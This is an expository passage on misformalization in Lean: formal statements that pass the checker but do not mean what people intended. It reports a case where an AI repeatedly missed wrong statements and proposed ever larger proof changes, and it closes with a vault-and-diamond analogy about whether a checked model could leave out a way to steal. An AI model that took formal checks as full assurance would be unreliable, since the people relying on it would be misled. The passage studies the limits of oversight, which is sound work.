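The checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement is what they meant. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that looks right may have an unintended meaning. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) calls a formal statement that doesn't match the intended one a *misformalization*. The error may come from translating a clear statement badly, from an informal statement that leaves out details, or from one that was never what its author intended. Several attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 led mathematicians to refine the original question, much as the wheelchair case could lead the councillor to refine her rule.

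AI systems can overlook such errors. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three wrong statements that an AI had checked several times without finding the errors. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger changes to the proofs. A person found the errors by constructing counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and that they look for counterexamples to any nontrivial inequality.

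This is an equivalence query that an expert has a good chance of answering. A statement may be a few lines long even if its proof takes thousands, it uses concepts the expert knows, and the expert can test it on small cases. To get similar assurance about the vault, someone would have to formally define "the diamond is still there" and formally model the locks, the cameras and anything a thief might do. A checker could then confirm that a plan keeps the diamond safe in the model, but people would have to judge whether the model left out a way to steal it.
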